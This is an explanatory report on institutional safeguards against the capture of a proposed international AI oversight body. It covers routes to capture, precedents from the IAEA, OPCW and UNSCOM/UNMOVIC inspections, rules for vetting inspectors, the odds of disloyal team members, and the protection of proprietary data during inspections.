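# Institutional safeguards against capture of an international AI body

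## What capture means and what body is being proposed

An international AI body is a proposed organisation through which governments would jointly oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some proposals would have it only assess the science, while others would let it write safety standards, inspect the companies that build the systems, or decide which systems those companies may build. Governments already run comparable organisations for nuclear material, chemical weapons and climate science, but none for AI. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission called on United Nations members to explore creating one.

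Many governments worry about who would end up running an international AI body. A great power might pick the director, a group of allies might vote down every awkward finding, or spies might join the inspection teams. This is called capture, and safeguards are the rules on staff, votes, money and information that the body's founders adopt to make it harder.

### Capture and its five routes

The term "capture" comes from the study of domestic regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, uses "regulatory capture" for the process by which industries come to dominate the agencies that oversee them. It credits the theory to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Ernesto Dal Bó, also an economist, gives a broader definition that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention,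 including ordinary lobbying. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on regulating language models, adds a cultural form in which officials come to see the problem as the industry does, even if no money changes hands.

Industry is only one of several interests that could capture an international body. Capture means control or misuse of the institution by an interest that it should oversee or treat impartially. This is narrower than influence. Member states fund international organisations and ought to steer them, but influence becomes capture when a state distorts a decision that should be the same whoever it concerns. Capture is also different from weakness, since a body with no powers can be honest and still useless. Capture is hard to see from outside because a captured body and an honest one that happens to agree with the captor may publish the same report. Safeguards should therefore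 also help outsiders tell the two apart.

The most obvious ways for governments to capture an international body are through its appointments and its funding. The choice of the next UN Secretary-General, the organisation's chief official, shows how few states can block an appointment. ABC News reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that the fifteen-member Security Council had held ten straw polls by the end of November without agreeing on a candidate. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven votes in favour, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, which each have a veto. Three permanent members opposed another candidate, Rafael Grossi, who heads the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The article doesn't suggest that his candidacy has affected inspections. Still, a chief inspector who needs the consent of five particular governments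 for his next job has a reason not to offend them. Governments can also put pressure on a body by paying it less, and American funding cuts have hit the UN hard.

A bloc of states can block action by voting together, much as a great power can with a veto. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a report by the UN human rights office on China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The report stayed public, but the bloc prevented the debate without anyone having to refute the report.

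An intelligence service needs votes less, because it can place its own people on the staff or recruit existing staff. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the inspection commission that December, partly because of the affair.

Industry can gain influence over an AI body through its greater expertise. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, launched an AI commission with more than 40 founding members. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they include figures from Anthropic, Amazon, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nobody has shown that they steer the commission wrongly. But Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the companies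 have far more expertise than the governments and international bodies meant to check them, and a body in that position has few ways of noticing self-serving advice. *Law Proofing the Future* says AI is unusually prone to capture because of this information gap, fast innovation and concentrated resources.

The last route to capture needs no outsider, because the secretariat (the permanent staff, as distinct from the member states) can start to serve its own interests. In 2022 the head of UNOPS, the UN agency that manages construction and procurement for other agencies, resigned after journalists revealed that the agency had put tens of millions of dollars of accumulated funds into ventures linked to a single businessman. Most cases are probably less dramatic, such as when staff seek a bigger mandate or delay a finding that would endanger next year's budget.

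These routes overlap in practice. In a secondment, for example, a government lends an official to the secretariat but remains the official's employer, so it both supplies money and places a person.

### What the body might do, and what a captor would gain

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions, of which four concern research and access to technology and four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. Four of that paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which doesn't make it wrong but does show that industry can gain influence as early as the proposal stage. The functions that matter most for capture are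 scientific assessment, standards, inspection and the approval of training runs, listed roughly from least to most valuable to a captor.

*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) proposes a much more modest body than the other four. A panel would read AI organisations' public answers about who holds control over their systems and publish which answers hold up. An adequate answer names a person, gives a date and a number, and describes a stop that someone has exercised or independently tested, or else admits that neither has happened. The panel would neither inspect models nor certify them as safe. Someone who captured it could obtain a favourable verdict for an organisation they wanted to help, but the criteria are public and any reader could repeat the assessment.

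Capture matters a little more when a body's job is scientific assessment. Ho and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI that would establish a scientific position on the technology's opportunities and risks, and they name politicisation as one of its main problems. Whoever captured the commission would want it to play down an inconvenient risk. In climate science, other researchers could object and point to the data. That is harder in AI because research on digital technologies often faces restrictions on data access, as Bak-Coleman and others argue in work that *International AI Institutions* summarises. If the decisive evidence is on company servers, outside researchers will struggle to correct the commission.

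If the body sets standards, a captor can write ones that its own companies already meet and its rivals' companies do not. The harm depends on the penalty for failing them. In a scheme by Trager and others, covered in the same review, an international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, and states would raise trade barriers against any jurisdiction without a certificate. Domestic regulators would carry out the inspections, which Trager and others consider an advantage because fewer industrial secrets would leave the country. Spies would therefore have much less to gain from the organisation, but whoever controlled it could shut competitors out of markets.

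Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues have proposed an authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance. Whoever controlled these inspectors might obtain secrets such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or the methods behind them. They could also shape a sensitive finding, meaning a formal conclusion that a state or developer has broken a rule or built something dangerous. Later inspectors may correct a false finding that clears the guilty or accuses the innocent, but they cannot take back stolen weights.

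The greatest power proposed for an international AI body is the power to permit or forbid AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities. The ban would cover training runs as large as those behind some models that existed in 2025, since the paper's estimates are about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Whoever captured this body could hold back a rival's whole AI industry, including laboratories of ordinary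 size, while letting their own proceed.

Under that draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its initial members would be the United States and China, which host most of the restricted developers. By the definition above, this looks like capture written into the founding text. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two powers and that a small number of decision-makers keeps the agreement quick to adapt. Both points are reasonable, but neither would reassure a government outside the council, which would be giving up the right to large training runs while relying on assurances from the two states with most to gain from its abstaining. Scher and colleagues concede that verification may leak sensitive information and that the agreement opens some pathways to authoritarian risk, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

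The ordering from assessment to approval is only rough, because the functions depend on one another. If a scientific panel's judgement that a model has crossed a danger threshold automatically triggers inspections or a halt, the panel becomes worth capturing too.

### What exists in late 2026

The present push for a new body dates from 21 September 2026. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), an announcement from the Finnish president's office, credits the initiative to President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The launch signatories of its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), were leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along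 with the president of the European Commission. A day later, the signatories were 21 countries plus the Commission, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither of the chief frontier states, the states that host developers of the most capable models, was on the launch list. Most signatories are states that would be affected by such a body's findings but do not host the companies it would examine.

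They make three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." The wording of this last request is cautious, since agreeing to "explore" an institution commits nobody to a treaty, and "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. The phrase about thresholds may prove the most contentious, because somebody would have to make the sensitive finding that a developer had crossed one.

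In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of experts that assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, and the panel presented its first report. Stokel-Walker quotes Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both, as expecting no chance to give them more power before a review in 2027 or 2028. Governments are already paying attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in September's General Debate mentioned AI, compared with only five statements four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, where the United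 States and China took opposite positions on global governance.

Nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is dated 9 November and published by the Dutch government. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta. The parties commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

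The Declaration creates no institution. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities", developers support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and the parties only see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, and the wording, at least, supports that criticism. The Declaration also includes the companies among the parties that will build the evaluation framework for their own products. Leaving them out would be foolish because they have the expertise, but the framework would need an outside check before a new body adopted it as a standard.

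Other efforts are narrower. The ITU is setting up a focus group on keeping AI agents identifiable and under human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work together on testing and on international AI governance, but the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. It adds that the British institute has no basis in legislation, and that political decisions changed its scope within 15 months of its founding. Governments may redirect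 their own institutes, but an international body that relied on them for its technical work would be affected by each change.

As of early December 2026, no global body has the power to inspect an AI developer. The European Commission comes closest, with some powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, but it enforces only EU law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a technical survey from April, found that international proposals for controlling computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation. It also found that they depend on tools, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance.

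### Four bodies for comparison, and a test

Nobody has built an AI inspectorate, so the evidence on safeguards has to come from elsewhere. Politicians usually cite the nuclear case, as one candidate for UN Secretary-General did in September, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 and took on a larger role under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), they make both scheduled and short-notice visits, and they have wider powers, including environmental sampling, in countries that have accepted an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol.

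The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty that took effect in 1997. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to another member's territory. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions, although the treaty has never entered into force. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments and conducts no inspections. It aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

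None of these bodies fits AI closely. Missing uranium shows up as a gap in the accounts, but someone can copy a model's weights without leaving one. The scholar Roberts points out in *International AI Institutions* that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment. Research on AI risk has far less agreement to build on. But these bodies have dealt with great powers, voting blocs and spies for decades, and a new body would most need to learn from that experience.

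Each safeguard is judged on four questions: which route to capture it closes, which routes it leaves open, whom it reassures, and how much it reduces the body's speed or competence. The second question is easy to neglect, but closing one route can widen another. For example, a director whom no government can dismiss is safe from great powers but also freer to run the body for the staff's benefit. The third question matters because states have different worries. A frontier state worries mainly that its secrets will leak and that rivals will gain a say over its companies. A non-frontier state, which has no frontier AI developers, worries that the frontier states will run the body for themselves.

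Barring anyone who has worked for an AI company from serving as an inspector would block much of the industry's route to capture. Inspectors would still depend on the companies' documents and perhaps on their way of framing the problem, and the ban would do nothing about votes or spies. It would probably reassure Kenya more than the United States. A serious drawback is that it would exclude many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model, because they learned by helping to build one.

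## Multinational inspection teams

The usual protection against inspectors who secretly work for a government is to draw the team from many countries, so that colleagues from elsewhere can notice if one inspector distorts the evidence. How well this works depends a good deal on who employs them and who can remove them from the list of inspectors.

### Three models of inspection

The simplest arrangement is for states to inspect each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how this worked under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks coming out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Nobody expected the inspectors to be neutral, because each openly worked for one government, and there was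 no shared institution to capture. The United States and China could do something similar for AI, such as having inspectors from both countries approve large training runs. Other states would gain much less, because they could not tell whether the two governments had quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations.

Alternatively, states can create an organisation that employs its own inspectors, as they did with the OPCW, which has about 100. These inspectors take instructions from the organisation's director and work on behalf of all its members, so a small state gets the same inspectors as a large one. The drawback is that states then have a reason to try to capture the organisation.

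States can also borrow inspectors from an existing organisation. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the job of checking compliance to the IAEA, which was then about eleven years old. Borrowing saves years of hiring and training, but the new treaty inherits the older organisation's political problems. For AI there is hardly anyone to borrow from. Government AI institutes come closest, but their testers are national officials. Lending them to an international body would be secondment, which caused serious trouble for the UN in Iraq.

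Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined how often states have chosen each model, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties rely on inspectors from the parties 95% of the time and on institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties the institutional share is 47.4%. The researchers give two reasons for the difference. Two states can organise mutual inspections more easily than a hundred can, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

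They see this as a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. It is a precedent, but 47.4% is less than half. The percentages also seem to be shares of mechanisms rather than treaties, since no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9%. A treaty with many mechanisms would therefore count for more than one with few. More importantly for capture, the figures show which inspectors states chose, not how well those inspectors withstood pressure.

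Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new organisation for AI rather than adding the work to the IAEA's duties. Their design takes its institutions mainly from the OPCW and its reliance on sensors from the CTBTO. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked odd or a state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities. An unexplained jump in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They want the automatic trigger because states have tended not to request challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power.

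This would make capture harder in some ways, because fewer visits give a spy fewer opportunities and an automatic trigger works even when every government is afraid to make an accusation. But influence would shift to whoever decides how large a jump counts as unexplained. By raising that threshold slightly, a captor could spare a friendly company every surprise inspection without corrupting any inspectors.

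Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also leave states free to monitor each other with their own satellites and other means. All ten clauses in their data that forbid interference with such monitoring come from bilateral treaties, so a multilateral version would be new. The monitoring would let states with good intelligence services check the body's reports, though poorer states would still have to trust those reports.

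### From the list of inspectors to the signed report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out how the OPCW puts together its inspection teams. The secretariat sends every member state the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. A state then has 30 days to reject anyone on the list, without giving a reason, and is taken to have accepted anyone it does not reject. An inspector whom one state rejects can still work in other countries, and the secretariat proposes more names if it needs them.

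A state may also object to an inspector whom it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the secretariat has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone on that team. This prevents a government from checking who is coming and excluding the one inspector who would know where to look. If rejections leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work, the director-general takes the matter to the Executive Council, the smaller group of member states that governs the OPCW between full conferences.

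The IAEA's rules give the inspected state more control than the OPCW's do. Under the IAEA's model agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency must obtain the state's consent to each inspector, and IAEA rules allow the state 30 days to reply. The state can still object at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. The model agreement's paragraph on inspectors contains neither the OPCW's waiting period nor its protection for a team already on its way. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer them to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

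There is a good reason to let states reject inspectors without explanation. A government may know that an inspector is a spy but be unable to prove it without exposing its own sources. Frontier states would probably refuse to join an AI body that did not give them this veto. But a government can also use the veto to remove inspectors because they are good at their job.

In September 2023, for example, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors who were experts in uranium enrichment, the process that can produce material for a bomb. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He called the step unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

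Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. In October, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the inspectors had political agendas, which the rules did not require him to prove. The foreign ministry's explanation is more revealing because it concerns what four governments did rather than how the inspectors behaved. The agreed remedy for such cases is referral to the Board, but the Board took no action against Iran at its November meeting, according to *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023).

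An AI body could keep states' veto over inspectors but limit the damage it does. For example, each state might reject up to a tenth of the inspectors without giving reasons, and need the governing council's approval to reject more. The OPCW's 30-day delay and its ban on last-minute removals would also be worth copying. A drawback of the cap is that if a state correctly identified more spies than it could freely reject, it would have to share its evidence or accept some of them.

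Some rules exclude inspectors by nationality, even when no one suspects the individual. For challenge inspections, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team, although the requesting state does name an observer. The ban makes it harder for the accusing state to dictate the findings or for the accused state to soften them, but it doesn't stop an intelligence service from recruiting inspectors of other nationalities.

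Excluding whole nationalities can also remove expertise that is hard to replace. Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors in 2007 and afterwards refused anyone from the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. According to the Associated Press (2010), IAEA officials said experts from these countries had knowledge of weapons research that the agency could not teach. The problem would be worse in AI. If the United States requested a challenge inspection in China, the OPCW's rule would exclude both Americans and Chinese, who probably make up most of the people who have built frontier models.

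For a challenge inspection, the OPCW's director-general picks the team from a special list that should be as geographically diverse as possible. He also decides the team's size, which must be the minimum the job requires. This gives one official a lot of influence. A captured director could choose a team that looks diverse but consists entirely of people from friendly governments.

After an inspection, the team has 24 hours to go through its preliminary findings with the host. The team leader signs them, and the host's representative countersigns only to show that he has seen them. The inspectors then have ten days to write a final report, which stays confidential. Inspectors who disagree may attach their observations, and the host can add written comments. The right to attach a disagreement seems particularly useful against capture, because a dishonest team leader can't present the report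 as unanimous if a colleague objects.

AI inspection reports would in one respect be easier to distort than chemical ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical inspectors can often check whether a banned substance is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. An inspector who wants to protect a company has more leeway when the question is one of judgement, and other inspectors will find it harder to prove that he wasn't just being cautious.

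### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. Governments seconded and paid nearly all its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Secondment was a reasonable choice at first, because the UN quickly needed specialists whom governments already employed, and many people on the Security Council and in the teams expected the work to last about a year.

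But the inspectors still had employers at home. Iraq complained that a few states were using UNSCOM to collect intelligence, and for a time it banned American inspectors. Iraq had reason to discredit UNSCOM because it was hiding weapons programmes, but the complaint turned out to be partly true.

In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration admitted installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It had given the relevant parts to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer,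 and kept other material for itself. American officials argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Butler firmly denied that his team had helped anyone to spy.

A second *Washington Post* story in March described a separate operation. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They also hid antennas in it, which picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders, according to Springer's account in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. This had nothing to do with banned weapons. The newspaper's sources said UNSCOM neither knew about the operation nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM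 in the dark, as CBS News reported in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

Better vetting might have kept the technicians with the hidden antennas out of UNSCOM, but it would not have prevented the radio interception, which UNSCOM requested because it could not do the work alone. An inspectorate that depends on a state for its equipment gives that state a way to use the inspections for its own ends, however loyal the staff are. The OPCW's rules address this risk fairly well. Its secretariat keeps the inspection equipment in its custody and protects it against tampering, and the host state may examine it on arrival.

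The Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how inspections could resume. Fourteen of its twenty members, including Duelfer, came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so its recommendations came largely from within the inspection bodies. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) called for a renovated commission with "a clear United Nations identity" and more direct employees. The panel also wanted the UN to limit its use of experts lent free of charge by governments, and wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

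The staffing plan that the United Nations (2000) published about a year after the panel reported made most of UNMOVIC's staff UN employees. They were therefore subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC would train extra specialists in advance and give them UN contracts whenever it called them up. It could still use government-paid experts, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.

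Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, gave UNSCOM's remaining staff no automatic right to a job. He wanted to keep some of their experience but said he would dismiss anyone he caught working for another agency, according to Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. UNMOVIC did not have to tell governments which of their citizens it hired. Hansard's *United Nations Monitoring Verification* records that in 2002 a British minister could tell Parliament only that, as far as the government knew, seven Britons worked there full-time. A government will find it harder to pressure employees if nobody has officially told it who they are.

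The Mail & Guardian counted about 270 people from 44 countries on the new team, roughly three times as many countries as UNSCOM had drawn on. Only 27 members were American, and only a quarter had worked for UNSCOM.

From November 2002, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in 111 days and found no hidden weapons of mass destruction, although the American government insisted that they existed. The treaty specialist Trevor Findlay notes in *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, published in Arms Control Today, that a much longer American-led search after the invasion failed to overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. This is good evidence that the United States had not captured UNMOVIC's findings, but much weaker evidence that nobody on the team was spying. The inspectors had only a few months in Iraq, whereas UNSCOM's hidden antennas had apparently worked for about three years before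 anyone reported them.

UNMOVIC also had advantages that an AI body might lack. Iraq kept it out for almost three years, which gave it time to recruit and train, and then opened its sites under threat of invasion. Ending secondment would also be harder in AI, because governments and companies already employ the specialists, and companies pay several times what an inspectorate can offer.

### How much a mixed team protects

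A randomly chosen inspection team is much more likely to include at least one disloyal inspector, who could leak secrets, than a disloyal majority, which could distort the report. Suppose an AI body has 60 inspectors, 6 of whom secretly serve a government, and it randomly picks a team of 8, the average size of UNMOVIC's teams. Of the roughly 2.56 billion possible teams, about 1.04 billion, or 41%, include none of the six, so the chance of including at least one is about 59%. A disloyal majority would require at least five of the six on the same team. Only 150,255 of the possible teams meet that condition, which is about 0.006%, or one in 17,000.

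A mixed team therefore protects the honesty of a report far better than it protects secrets. To falsify a finding, a disloyal inspector has to persuade or outvote loyal colleagues, but he can memorise a design or warn a company without anyone's help. Repeated inspections increase the risk of a leak. After five inspections with a newly drawn team each time, the chance that at least one disloyal inspector has taken part is about 99%. The inspections in Iraq fit this pattern. American intelligence exploited UNSCOM, yet UNMOVIC later confirmed UNSCOM's broad conclusion that most of Iraq's banned weapons were gone.

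The calculation assumes that the body actually picks teams at random and that loyalties are independent, so the remaining 54 inspectors make up their own minds and don't follow a bloc. The table below gives the results for the original case and four variations.

| Team and roster | At least one disloyal member | Disloyal majority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from 60, of whom 6 are disloyal | 59% | 0.006% |
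| 8 from 60, of whom 1 is disloyal | 13% | impossible |
| 4 from 60, of whom 6 are disloyal | 35% | 0.2% |
| 8 from 40, of whom 6 are disloyal, after the host has rejected 20 loyal inspectors | 76% | 0.05% |
| 8 from 60, of whom 24 follow the same bloc | 99% | 16% |

Even with excellent vetting, secrets remain at considerable risk, because a single spy on the roster has a 13% chance of joining any given team. Smaller teams are less likely to leak secrets, but disloyal inspectors can more easily gain a majority on them. If a state rejects loyal inspectors, a disloyal majority becomes about eight times more likely, though still improbable.

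Blocs do far more damage. If 24 of the 60 inspectors take the same side, they will have a majority in roughly one inspection out of six. They might side together because they come from allied countries, or because they trained at the same few companies and learned to see the risks in the same way, even if none of them is a spy. Reserving seats for each region would make such majorities rarer. But if the six disloyal inspectors in the original example served rival governments, even five of them on one team might not agree on what to falsify. None of these percentages need hold if a director chooses the team, so an AI body would do well to draw the names by lot, perhaps within groups that ensure enough technical skill and a mix of regions.

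A multinational team does little to reassure a frontier state that mainly fears theft unless the rules also limit what the inspectors may see. It should reassure non-frontier states more, because they mostly need an honest report from the body.

The risk of a dishonest report is this small only if a majority of the inspectors decides what the report says. If every inspector had to agree, one disloyal member could block a finding, and there is a 59% chance that the team has at least one. If the leader alone decided and the body chose the leader at random, there would be a 10% chance that the leader was disloyal. Requiring a second randomly chosen member to sign would reduce the chance that both signatories are disloyal to about 0.8%, but there would be a 19% chance that at least one is disloyal and can hold up the report. The OPCW's practice of requiring one signature and attaching any disagreements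 avoids that deadlock, provided that someone outside the team reads the attachments.

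## Protecting proprietary data during inspections

A mixed team cannot stop one of its members from memorising a design, so a host with secrets has to control what the inspectors see. Chemical and nuclear negotiators developed several ways to do this, and AI researchers have added others that rely on cryptography. All of these methods may also hide information that an honest inspector needs.

### What an inspection could give away

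A developer's most obvious secret is its model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. But weights are fairly easy to protect from a visitor. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which is far too much to memorise. A developer that bans storage devices and monitors its outgoing network traffic has dealt with most of the risk that inspectors will take the weights. Training data are also bulky, but a list of their sources would be much easier to take.

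Some training methods are simple enough for an inspector to memorise. For example, many current models process each piece of text with only a few specialised parts of the network, which makes them far cheaper to run. Before researchers published that idea, a one-sentence description of it would have been valuable to a rival.

An AI idea is more exposed during an inspection than a centrifuge design because a competent rival already has the chips to try it. A visitor to a centrifuge hall can count the machines and see how the pipes connect them, but to build one he would also need the right alloys, very precise machining and a factory capable of both. States still worry about what visitors might see. In 2004 Brazil screened off the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect its technology, and it argued with the IAEA for months before they agreed on inspections that kept the machines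 largely out of sight.

Even a vague description of a confidential idea can be risky. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some of the removals were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information.

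A tour of a data centre can also show how many chips a developer has and how it connects them, which might let a rival estimate the size of the developer's next model. Inspectors may notice security weaknesses that would help someone steal the weights later. Attackers can also target the inspectors' own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

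### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. A state must reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but what it reveals may make it less secure. One of the report's examples is Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UNSCOM inspectors, who he feared would expose his security services.

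The trade-off is worse when the information is more sensitive and when rivals know less of it already. Armed forces, for example, may refuse to say where their AI chips are, even though a list of locations would be very useful to an inspector. If rivals' spies have already seen everything an inspection would reveal, those rivals learn nothing new from the inspection, but a body with a hundred members might still pass the secret to states that had not discovered it.

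Designers of inspections have most control over specificity, meaning how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because inspectors would have had to search civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets, to tell defensive from offensive work. A check that showed compliance and revealed nothing else would involve no trade-off between verification and secrecy, however secret the site. Harack and colleagues accept that no real method will achieve this, but think some could come close.

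### On-site review and managed access

The simplest precaution is to let inspectors read whatever they need at the developer's office, on the developer's computers, without taking copies away. This protects weights and data reasonably well, but it doesn't protect ideas that an inspector can remember.

Managed access goes further by letting the host hide things unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, a host facing a challenge inspection may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. It may also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. Because a state could use these measures to hide evidence of a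 violation, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it kept hidden is unrelated to one.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol similarly lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, among other things, but the arrangements must still let the agency give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA has used these powers in inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's version has been tested much less, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

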